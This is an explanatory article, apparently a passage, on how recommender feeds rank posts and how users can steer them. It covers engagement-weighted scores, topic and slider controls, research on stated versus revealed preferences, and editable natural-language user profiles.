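# User-steerable recommendation: telling a recommender what you want, and whether it could learn this from your behaviour

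## How a recommender chooses items and where a user can intervene

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person from a large collection, such as the posts in a social media feed or the films on a streaming service. Most recommenders choose items by predicting what the person will click, watch or like. User-steerable recommenders also let people say what they want to see more or less of, or correct the system's profile of them.

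*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes a case in which prediction from behaviour goes wrong. A person whose friend is being tested for a serious disease spends two weeks reading about it, watching videos that explain it and clicking on news of possible cures. The results are reassuring and the person stops worrying, but the feed may keep showing items about the disease, because two weeks of this activity look just like a lasting interest. Watch time is a poor guide here because, as Trattner points out, a person can finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true. What this person could do about the feed depends on how the videos got into it.

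### Retrieval

Large recommenders work as a funnel. Retrieval first narrows a huge stock of items to a pool of candidates, and ranking then scores and orders them. Instagram's Explore page, for example, starts from billions of posts, far too many for a careful model to examine each time somebody opens the app (Meta, 2023). Methods that need little computation therefore fetch a few thousand, and methods that need more work on fewer and fewer. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes the same funnel for the rest of Instagram, where machine learning also determines which comments surface and which notifications count as important.

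Explore draws its candidates from several sources. Some follow simple rules, such as fetching trending posts. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, items or people, with similar things represented by similar numbers. In Substack's *Demystifying the feed*, the company's head of machine learning describes turning a reader's language, location, subscriptions and specified interests into "a numerical representation", which the system can compare with items it might show.

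Instagram produces its embeddings with two neural networks, one for users and one for posts. Training moves a user's embedding close to the embeddings of posts that the user is likely to engage with. The system can compute post embeddings ahead of time, so when the user opens Explore, it only has to compute the user's embedding and look up the nearest posts. But because each network processes only users or only posts, retrieval cannot use facts about the pair, such as how often this user has liked this author's posts. Meta says such facts are usually the most powerful inputs.

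Another source on Explore finds posts similar to those the user has liked, saved or shared. For the reader with the sick friend, it would use each explainer video they saved to find more.

### Ranking and the score

Explore ranks in two steps. A light model goes through the thousands of candidates, having learned to guess which ones a heavier model would place near the top. The heavier model then examines the best 100 and predicts, for each, how likely the user is to click it, like it, or press "see less". Clicks and likes are forms of engagement, which Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, define as actions that a user takes on an item, watch time included. Their paper came out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, and it describes the core of a ranking algorithm as typically a linear combination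 of engagement predictions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the general form as a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ · f₁(u, i) + w₂ · f₂(u, i) + …

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each f is one signal, usually the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that signal.

Suppose a platform gives a like the weight 1 and a comment the weight 5, and its model makes these predictions for two posts:

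| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, comment weight 5 | Score, comment weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Post A scores 1 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.40 and post B scores 1 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25, so A comes first, even though the user is twice as likely to like B. If the comment weight drops to 1, B comes first. The order changes at a weight of 2. The two columns of scores differ only in how much the platform values a comment. According to Carroll and colleagues, platforms typically pick the weights through A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results.

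Weights can also be negative. Meta subtracts a term for the predicted chance that the user will choose "see less". If the platform in the example subtracted 10 times that chance, and the model predicted 0.02 for post A and zero for post B, A's score would drop by 0.20 and fall below B's.

The social network X publishes the code for its "For You" feed, and on 13 August 2026 it added the working values of the weights, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through that release, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that the particular viewer will take that action, and the formula doesn't count what other people have done. Some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so the predicted probability of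 one is tiny and can affect the order only if its weight is large.

These values change over time. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on successive releases by the commentator Mick, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026, when the weight on a like was 0.708. With those weights, a 1 per cent predicted chance of "not interested" lowers the score about as much as a 79 per cent predicted chance of a like raises it.

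Cunningham and colleagues report that the full algorithm often adds hundreds of other terms or adjustments to this sum. X, for example, multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and lowers the score of each further post by the same author. From a few thousand candidates, X keeps 50 after scoring and shows the viewer 35. The extra 15 replace any posts that later visibility checks remove.

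Engagement predictions rest on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what a person does. Stated preferences are those the person expresses in words, settings or survey answers. The two can differ. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest. Controls are meant to add stated preferences to a process that otherwise relies largely on revealed ones.

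### Where a user can act

The most familiar control applies to a single item. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* tells users to select "Not Interested" in the menu on a post, after which the system "will attempt to filter out similar content". But one press does not show what "similar" should mean. If the reader in Trattner's case presses the button on a hospital documentary, the complaint could be about the disease, the broadcaster or the documentary style. Likes are ambiguous too, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys likes the Grammys, the artist or the dress. Negative feedback can still have a large effect. When Twitter (now X) released its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback, since users could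 improve their feeds by spending some time giving such feedback, but judged that more explicit controls would be far better.

A topic control removes some of the guesswork because the user names the subject. Instagram's Your Algorithm lets people opt in or out of topics (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). The reader could opt out of videos about the illness without first having to find one, provided the system has a topic that roughly matches it.

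An editable profile is a readable description of a user's interests that the user can correct and the recommender then uses. It might list the illness as an interest inferred from behaviour, and the reader could delete it. Most recommenders have no such profile. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X represents a viewer by a learned embedding and recent interactions. The embedding is a list of numbers, which nobody can correct by hand.

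Some designs let the user change how the score is calculated. MySky, a feed that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built for the social network Bluesky, scores each post for how likely the user is to engage with it and for how constructive it is. Its sliders, shown in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), set how much each of these counts. In the worked example, a user with such a slider could turn the comment weight down from 5 to 1 and see post B first. Carroll and colleagues add a request in ordinary language to the sum as one more weighted term. Sliders on general qualities are imprecise, though. Turning down engagement would lower the illness videos, but also everything else the user tends to click on.

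Changing the ranking weights only reorders what retrieval has fetched. If nearly every candidate concerns the illness, no setting of the weights will produce a varied feed. Carroll and colleagues raise this objection to systems that use AI to re-rank a small set of posts already in the feed, since re-ranking too limited a pool may not reflect what the user asked for. Their own method lets a request influence retrieval as well. MySky has a second panel of sliders for the pool. In a screenshot, 30 per cent of candidates come from accounts the user follows, 20 per cent from posts those accounts liked, 25 per cent from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25 per cent from popular posts, with a time window of seven days. Raising one share lowers the others. For the reader whose own recent behaviour is the problem, cutting the share based on liked authors and topics looks like a better remedy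 than any change to the weights.

Finally, a person can switch to a different feed. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* explains how to choose a "Following" view, which puts the newest posts first. In the European Union, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, as Trattner notes. Bluesky users can choose feeds by outside developers, such as MySky, which has more than 60,000 daily users. Switching removes the illness videos the reader no longer wants, but it also discards everything useful the old feed had learned. DiResta and Kramer observe that a purely chronological feed gives the most prominence to whoever posts most often.

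### Steering, searching, filtering, liking and following

Steering a recommender means giving it an instruction about what to show later. People do several other things in a feed that also change later recommendations, and these are easy to confuse with steering.

A person who searches for the name of a disease wants an answer now and has expressed no wish about next week's videos. Yet TikTok's one-page guide, *Control your scroll*, lists the topics a person has searched for among the things that shape the feed, along with likes, follows and watch time. By contrast, a steering request such as "never show me angry content about U.S. politics", an example from Carroll and colleagues, retrieves nothing when the user makes it but should apply to every feed afterwards.

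A like is a reaction to one item, and the system uses that reaction as evidence of the user's preferences. Some people like posts to train the feed, and Meta lists the Like button among the ways to customise Explore. But most likes are not meant to train the feed, and the system cannot tell which ones are.

Following an account is harder to classify. Cunningham and colleagues count it as a user control, along with blocking and muting. That seems right, since a follow is a deliberate request for an account's posts, but it doesn't let the user choose among those posts. Someone who follows a local newspaper, for example, can't use the follow to ask for less of its disaster coverage while keeping its council news.

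A filter removes whatever matches a rule. The code that X (2026) published in May removes posts with muted keywords or from blocked authors before scoring, so even a high engagement prediction can't bring them back. This makes filters dependable but crude. A filter on the name of the illness would hide the friend's post about the good news and let through a video that mentions only the drug. A filter also leaves the order of the remaining posts unchanged, whereas steering is supposed to change it.

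### Fixed controls on TikTok and Substack

TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) announced a topic control and a stronger keyword filter. Manage Topics lets people set how often they see videos on more than ten broad subjects, including travel, nature and sports. The settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely", so even the lowest one only reduces a topic. To block videos outright, people can use Smart Keyword Filters, which cover a chosen word and use AI to catch synonyms. The tool displays the words it has added, and TikTok planned to let people deselect them individually and to raise the limit to 200 keywords. Social Media Today called the sliders "a bit of a ham-fisted way" to customise a feed. The reader in Trattner's case would probably agree, because turning down a subject as broad as health would reduce running advice and recipes as well as content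 about the illness.

Substack, a newsletter platform, launched its own feed controls on 14 October 2026. According to Substack's *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026), people can ask for more or less video, audio, long-form writing or community chatter, mute words and phrases, adjust the topics they follow, and have AI-generated material labelled. Two features go beyond TikTok's sliders. Users can adjust format separately from topic, so they can see less video without giving up any subject. One of Substack's examples, snoozing politics for a week, also has a time limit, which is close to what someone needs when an interest will last only a fortnight.

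On both services, the company has chosen the categories in advance. Trattner gives an example of a request that fits none of them well: "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos". It names a source to keep, a subject to reduce and a format.

Researchers looked for richer controls well before today's feeds existed. *Generating transparent, steerable recommendations from textual descriptions of items* (Green, Lamere and colleagues, 2009) compares items by the text that describes them and uses the same terms to explain and steer the results. A patent from the group, *Method and apparatus for user-steerable recommendations* (Alexander, Eck and colleagues, 2015), describes a system in which users adjust a cloud of weighted tags. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read and write ordinary language, have since made it possible to steer without a fixed list of tags.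 *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tests recommenders that people steer by editing a profile written in plain sentences.

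## What people say they want and what they click on

A slider or an editable profile is worth building only if a person's request deserves some weight when it conflicts with their behaviour. Economists have traditionally trusted the behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*: what people say may not predict what they do, and they may tailor their answers to whoever is asking. Whether to trust a click or an answer depends on the kind of want it expresses.

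### Momentary wants, considered wants and aspirations

A momentary want is whatever attracts a person at a given instant. A considered want is what they would choose after some thought, knowing their own habits and circumstances. An aspiration is a wish to be someone who wants different things. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, link the gap between what people say they want and what they do to fast, automatic thinking, and treat stated preferences as a stand-in for what people would choose after careful reflection. But a survey answer may express an aspiration instead.

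Someone on a diet might watch a cake-decorating video to the end late at night, tell the app "fewer cakes, more running" the next morning, and then skip every running video that appears. The request for fewer cakes was probably a considered want and the request for more running an aspiration, yet both came in the same sentence. Another dieter might watch the same video as a harmless substitute for cake and, on reflection, want to keep seeing such videos. Both have the same diet and the same watch time, so nobody can tell from the video's subject what either would want on reflection.

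Anger is different because people may not enjoy it even at the time. Somebody watches a speech by a politician they loathe and writes a furious reply. Afterwards they may wish they had never seen it, or they may think that such speeches need answering. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about the poster's own side. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show what the people sharing those posts wanted to see next.

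During a crisis, people may, on reflection, want to see the posts that make them feel worst. Suppose someone whose parents live near a flood reads grim updates for three hours. They would say that every update upset them and also that they needed to see it, so a feed that ranked posts by mood would fail them. But they might not endorse the third hour of reading. Neither a click nor a yes-or-no answer about one post can express how much they want to see and over what period.

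### Where words and clicks diverge

For broad subjects, what people say they want partly matches what they click on. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) analysed six months of logs from a mobile news app and compared the news categories 698 users had selected as interests with the ones they clicked most. The two matched better than chance would predict, but the selected interests covered only part of what people clicked most. Park notes that mismatches may come from breaking news, habit or the app's layout, and that the logs record which articles people opened but not whether they read them. A mismatch therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people misdescribed their interests.

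The divergence is clearer for individual posts. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in shuffled order and said whether they wanted tweets like each one. They also judged how angry, partisan or hostile each tweet was.

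Across all tweets, people rated the engagement-based selection slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). But they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, which answers on a three-point scale do only roughly, a political tweet from the engagement feed would be rated higher than one from the chronological feed about 45 times in 100. The feeds differed more in anger, and political tweets selected for engagement sounded angrier by 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets from the engagement feed also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Readers felt slightly happier too, so the ranking seems to have heightened emotion in general.

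These figures compare Twitter's engagement ranking with sorting by date, which involves no personal ranking. Users judged the engagement ranking only slightly better, and worse for politics. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users, and the audit covered a single point in time.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their general values instead of single posts. They also collected posts from the accounts these people followed, along with their For You feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or achievement. The researchers compared the order of each person's values with the order of values in the posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical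 ones. The correlation with people's values was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm boosted among those same posts.

Following an account is also behaviour, and here it agreed with the words. So did some forms of engagement:

| Behaviour | Match with stated values, Democrats | Match with stated values, Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
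| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to what offends them. X gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like, so someone who argues with posts may be shown more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues propose this loop as an explanation but have not tested it causally. The evidence on replies is thin because they made up 6.8 per cent of engagement events, and the analysis had 961 labelled events from 149 people. The same team's second study found the mismatch again for Democrats but a very slight match for Republicans.

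### Feeds that people build themselves

Kim and colleagues studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, giving more coins to the kinds they wanted in an ideal feed. They engaged no more with high-quality sources than with low-quality ones, but gave the high-quality ones significantly more coins.

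The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news despite giving that category one coin or none. Each chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old and a young conservative) and built a feed for that user from 15 real Facebook posts. The comparison was an "engagement-maximising" feed, which ordered the same posts by the reactions they had received on Facebook.

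To compare the feeds, the researchers used rank-biased overlap. At each depth d, this measure takes the share of posts that the top d places of the two feeds have in common, here called A(d). It then averages these shares, giving most weight to the top:

overlap = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p · A(2) + p² · A(3) + …]

The constant p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the first few places. Identical feeds score 1. If one feed begins A, B, C and the other begins B, A, D, they share no posts at depth 1, both posts at depth 2 and two of the three posts at depth 3.

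Feeds drawn from the same 15 posts overlap somewhat by chance. A random top three, for instance, shares 0.6 posts on average with the top three of the engagement feed. The researchers therefore generated random feeds as a baseline. The participants' feeds were less similar to the engagement feed than the random feeds were, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). If participants had ignored popularity, their feeds would have been about as similar to the engagement feed as the random ones. They must therefore have tended to move down or remove the posts with the most reactions.

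The result is striking, but the test was narrow. The engagement feed was based on a crowd's reactions rather than the 20 participants' own clicks, and the participants were choosing for somebody else. The researchers had also deliberately included conspiracy pages and hyper-partisan sources among the posts, and had selected people who showed a gap. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary person's feed is further from their wishes than a random one would be. Four participants produced something like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company that wants people to stay. The other two wanted trustworthy news but didn't know the outlets and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts, so even a sincere, considered wish may not help people who can't recognise what would satisfy it.

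In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people rank their own X feeds by 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores, much as platforms do for engagement. If a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, a post with 4 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. A boastful post with 6 for achievement and 3 for power scores 6 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 = 0.

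In a first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 62 per cent of the time. Moving additional sliders beyond that made little difference.

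The feeds that people configured ranked posts in an order almost unrelated to X's. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, meaning the two feeds put a given pair of posts in the same order about 53 per cent of the time. But sorting by almost any property unrelated to engagement would also give a correlation near zero. The result shows that X's order is only weakly related to the values people chose, but it does not show that they disliked that order. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the feed they had asked for, but did not test whether they would rather read it.

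### The case for giving words weight

Milli and colleagues say that supporters of stated preferences have two things to show: that words carry information which engagement lacks, and that ranking by words leads to better outcomes. A complete argument also needs a claim about what the words express and another about what a recommender ought to do:

1. People's words and their engagement often point to different content.
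2. Where they differ, the words usually lie closer to the person's considered wants.
3. A recommender should put considered wants ahead of momentary ones.
4. Ranking by words would give people more of what they asked for, without harms that outweigh the gain.

If all four hold, stated preferences should count for more in the ranking than they do now. Engagement could still count, and Milli and colleagues expect it to.

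The studies support the claim that what people say they want differs from what they engage with, at least for political posts and the quality of news. It is harder to show that what they say is closer to what they would want on reflection. Sceptics say that people can easily ask for long articles about climate policy without meaning it. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a partial answer in *Retentive Relevance*. At Meta, they asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. The answers predicted whether a person came back the next day better than engagement signals did, so what people say can help predict what they later do. But the question asks for a forecast, and a dieter might truthfully forecast coming back for more cake. The result shows that people answer sincerely, but not that they have reflected on what they want.

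A related objection, which applies to the interviews by Kim and colleagues, is that people state ideals when asked what they want. The researchers used fictional users so that participants would not feel judged on their own tastes, but building a feed for someone else invites people to prescribe what would be good for that person. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as a value for the feed, and only five mentioned entertainment. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a moderate correlation, 0.39 on average, between people's slider settings and their personal values, so wanting to see a value in a feed is not quite the same as holding it. The Twitter audit is less exposed to this objection because its participants judged tweets from their own timelines. They rated the engagement feed slightly above the chronological one, which would be odd if they were only stating ideals.

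Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants in the industry workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had often seen large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", the second of which is not about what the person wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that someone could even try out wordings until an innocuous question justifies a controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

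Even questions about what viewers themselves want can give different results. In the Meta study, answers about returning for similar videos correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the person's time, and at 0.58 with answers about whether it matched their interests. Each of those two questions therefore accounts for between a third and two-fifths of the variation in answers about returning. For learning and do-it-yourself videos, the intention to return correlated more strongly with time well spent, while for celebrities and fashion it correlated more strongly with interest. A platform that picks one question would thus favour some subjects over others. Asking can also change people's standards. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who were first interviewed about what they wanted rated every feed lower.

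Still, people's answers were not random. Kim and colleagues turned each person's coins into a ranking and found it closer to the feed the same person built in the later interview than to the engagement feed. The two tasks were quite different but gave similar results, though both may have measured the same ideal.

Defenders of clicks also argue that a click records a real trade-off. Time spent on one video is time taken from another, whereas a survey lets people approve of everything. Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the engagement-based feed than on the chronological one, and it would be patronising to treat all that time as a mistake. The coin task partly answers this objection to surveys by making people give up one kind of post to get more of another. Clicks are also limited, because they record choices only among the posts the feed showed at that moment. A click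 can show that the dieter preferred the cake video to the next item, but not whether the dieter would have wanted either on the screen. How well a better model of behaviour could infer such wants is a separate question. The gap between likes and replies on X suggests that some behaviour is as good a guide to people's values as what they say, and that platforms should not treat all behaviour alike.

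The claim that a recommender should put people's considered wants ahead of what they click on is an ethical one, and no audit can prove it. It seems right for a dieter who has asked for help with a habit. It is weaker when someone states an ideal they don't intend to live by, because filling their feed with lectures they won't watch doesn't help them.

Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from simulations. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored each 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and left readers happier. A real platform cannot ask about every post, so it has to predict the answers. One company at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. A deployed feed would therefore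 match people's wishes far less closely than the simulated one. Meta's researchers added predicted answers to the return question to a live ranking for 14 days, and found gains in content quality and engagement, along with effects on retention. That is encouraging, but the question was chosen to predict return visits, and people may, on reflection, want to visit less.

### Do user-chosen feeds become echo chambers?

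If people choose their own feeds, they may choose to hear only from their own side. The Twitter simulation gives this worry some support. The feed built from stated preferences contained less political hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the reduction was in hostility towards the reader's own side. It was also less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side.

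Kim and colleagues' findings were more hopeful. Their participants' feeds were about as politically balanced as the engagement feed, on a scale from 0 (all political posts from one side) to 1 (an even mix). Participants often named balance as a goal, and one put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader would see more than one kind of content. But the engagement feed in this study was mixed because the researchers had stocked the pool with sources from both sides. The similar scores show that participants kept some of the available variety when building a feed for somebody else. The Twitter audit is better evidence of whether people want opposing views in their own timelines, because its participants were answering for themselves.

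The audit's pool of posts was also small, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research by Amanda Agan and others on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw posts from their own racial or religious group. Favouring one's own political side may be more deliberate than favouring one's own race or religion.

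It is also uncertain how much a one-sided feed changes people's views. Readers' feelings about the two political sides did not differ significantly between the stated-preference feed and the engagement feed. The YouTube experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* compared more slanted with more balanced recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage, and found limited effects on polarisation. Neither result rules out slower effects, or effects on what people post.

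A feed can follow stated preferences and still limit hostility. When people can answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", many tweets tie, and the simulation broke ties at random. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties by ranking tweets without hostility first. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing readers' exposure to their own side, and it never placed a tweet the person had rejected above one they had asked for. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest a stronger limit, under which users could raise or lower a value only within a range set by the wider population. That would make it difficult to mute opposing values completely, but it would also overrule some considered preferences, including those of people with good reason to avoid a subject altogether.

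## Profiles that users can read and correct

People can correct a recommender's picture of them only if they can see it. An editable profile puts that picture into words they can change.

Users may be able to read a profile without being able to steer recommendations with it. A music service could show a listener a description of their taste while choosing songs from entirely different data. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi et al., 2026) describes the profiles now in use at Meta and defines legibility and steerability separately. A profile is legible if its entries let people judge whether the system's inferences match their interests. It is steerable if accepted edits persist, the recommender uses them, and controlled tests show that they change what people later see.

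### A summary as the only input

In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), Radlinski, Balog and colleagues proposed replacing the user's embedding with a short text. The system would summarise the user's preferences from ratings or past behaviour, within a fixed length limit, and recommend items using only that summary. Users could therefore read everything the system uses to judge their taste. In an earlier system by Balog and others, users could delete parts of sentences about their taste, but the recommender also used numerical tag weights that the sentences didn't contain.

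An invented example shows why letting users describe their tastes in words might help. A film fan likes *Kill Bill* and dislikes *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. From these and a few other ratings, the system infers that the fan dislikes romantic comedies, films about the Second World War and complicated films. All three inferences fit the ratings, but the fan rewrites them to say that they dislike drunken antics but enjoy refined romantic comedies, and avoid violence unless the cinematography is superb. The recommendations change from *The Waterboy* and *The Green Mile* to *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*. To convey the same exceptions through ratings, the fan would have to find and rate films that fit one explanation of their taste but not another.

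Radlinski and colleagues give other reasons. A person whose life has changed could rewrite a few sentences instead of waiting for new behaviour to outweigh the old. The text could include an aspiration, which past behaviour may not reveal. A newcomer to a service could write a summary, or bring one from elsewhere, before clicking on anything.

Radlinski and colleagues also discuss the proposal's drawbacks. A longer summary captures more of a person's tastes but takes more effort to check. Many people struggle to describe their tastes beyond phrases like "I like sci-fi", so choosing between ready-made sentences may suit them better than writing. And no short text can list every film a person has already seen, so a system needs other information to avoid recommending those films again.

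There was little evidence in 2022. The researchers gave LaMDA, a Google language model, three sample requests with suitable films and then asked it for more. Most of its suggestions fit, but it recommended *Se7en* as a film that reveals the killer at the beginning, although the film does so much later. Each request also described only one taste, which is far easier to match than all of a person's interests.

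### What an edit changes

Later designs kept the readable profile but mostly dropped the rule that recommendations must depend on it alone. They differ in what happens when a user changes a word in the profile.

Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023), in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, used a list of concepts. Their system, LACE, recommends texts such as research papers. It turns every sentence in the papers a user has saved into an embedding and picks the concepts closest to those sentences from a large stock. It then assigns each sentence to the few concepts it fits best. A concept's working representation is the weighted average of its sentences:

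v = (q₁ · s₁ + q₂ · s₂ + …) / (q₁ + q₂ + …)

Each s is a sentence embedding, and each q is how strongly that sentence is assigned to the concept. If "sentiment analysis" has one sentence with strength 1 and another with strength 0.5, the first makes up two-thirds of the average and the second one-third. Two researchers with the same words in their profiles will therefore get different papers.

Deselecting "sentiment analysis" removes that average from the calculation, and selecting only that concept ranks papers by that average alone. Renaming, adding or deleting a concept makes the system reassign all the sentences, so one edit can change the meaning of neighbouring concepts. Adding an interest that the saved papers don't cover is harder, because there are no suitable sentences to average. Mysore and colleagues consider this closer to search than to recommendation.

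When the researchers ranked papers by the concept names alone, without the sentences, the NDCG score on one collection of scientific papers fell from 0.29 to 0.13. NDCG runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items a person wants appear nearer the top. The quality of the recommendations therefore came mostly from the averages, which the user can't read but can switch on and off by name.

Twenty computer science researchers tried LACE in sessions of about an hour. On average, 74 per cent of the concepts in their initial profiles were right, and participants deleted about five concepts and added about one. Editing and selecting concepts improved the recommendations by 20 to 47 per cent, depending on the measure. But the experimenters had added loosely related papers to each person's saved ones, partly so that the profile would need correcting. A simpler system, in which people could only exclude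 individual papers from their history, brought gains of 18 to 40 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that editing a concept profile works better than removing papers from a history.

Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, used prose. A language model writes a summary of up to about 200 words from as many as 50 of the user's ratings, leaving out titles. One network turns the summary into an embedding and another does the same for the ratings. Training brings the two embeddings into line so that the system can blend them:

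blend = α · (summary) + (1 − α) · (ratings)

At α = 1 the system uses only the summary, and at α = 0 only the ratings. Editing the summary changes its embedding but not the ratings' embedding. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number in each embedding represents horror, and that both start at 0.8. The user deletes every mention of horror, and the summary's number drops to zero. At α = 0.5 the blend falls only to 0.4, because the number from the old ratings is still 0.8.

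Lowering α has its attractions, though. With one standard recommender and summaries by the language model LLaMA, Penaloza and colleagues got these NDCG scores:

| Collection | Ratings only | Summary only | Best blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens films | 0.264 | 0.272 | 0.282 |
| Netflix films | 0.540 | 0.509 | 0.544 |
| Goodbooks books | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.179 |

The summary alone did worse than the ratings on two of the three collections, while blending them did best on all three. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate α, but edits had more effect as α increased. A company that tunes α only for accuracy will therefore give users' edits less effect than they could have. Users could instead set α themselves, choosing how much weight the system gives to their summary relative to their ratings.

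In these tests, a language model, not real users, edited the TEARS summaries. It either swapped each user's favourite and least favourite genres or replaced one sentence with a few words about the plot of a film ranked between 100th and 500th. With α at 1, the replacement typically raised the film by tens of places, but a film that moves from 300th to 250th is still ranked too low for users to see.

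Both designs need text about the items, or a language model that already has information about them. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents CCBR, a system that generates its own descriptions. It uses AI models to describe clothes from photographs, films from trailers and songs from audio, without titles or artists' names. A language model then combines the descriptions of everything a user has chosen into one text profile. The user can edit the profile or add an item, such as a favourite song that is new to the system, and the system rewrites the profile to include it.

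A recommender could display a summary without using it, so Öncel and colleagues tested whether the text was "causally engaged". They had a language model add or remove one attribute in a profile and keep the rest. They compared the share of the top 20 recommendations with that attribute before and after the edit. If horror films take six of the 20 places before the edit and two afterwards, the change is −0.20. The recommendations moved in the intended direction, and further than in versions of TEARS built on the same recommenders. Broad genres were harder to shift. About half the films in the collection count as drama, and many of these also belong to other genres, such as romance, so removing drama would also remove many films in those genres.

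CCBR was less accurate than the ordinary recommenders, often by 3 to 5 per cent for films and by 9 to 32 per cent for songs. The paper describes CCBR as competitive, which seems fair for films but overstated for songs.

A further experiment showed that editing a profile may not have the effect a user expects. The researchers changed "the user enjoys horror" to "the user dislikes horror". A version of the system trained on profiles with both likes and dislikes reliably showed less horror afterwards, but a version trained only on descriptions of what people liked did not. The edited sentence is clear to any reader, and this version did use it, but it had never learned how "dislikes" should affect a ranking.

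### How Meta builds a profile

CLEAR is the system behind the interest profiles on Instagram and Facebook, and parts of it have been running for more than a year. It keeps the existing recommender and adds a layer of interests written in ordinary language.

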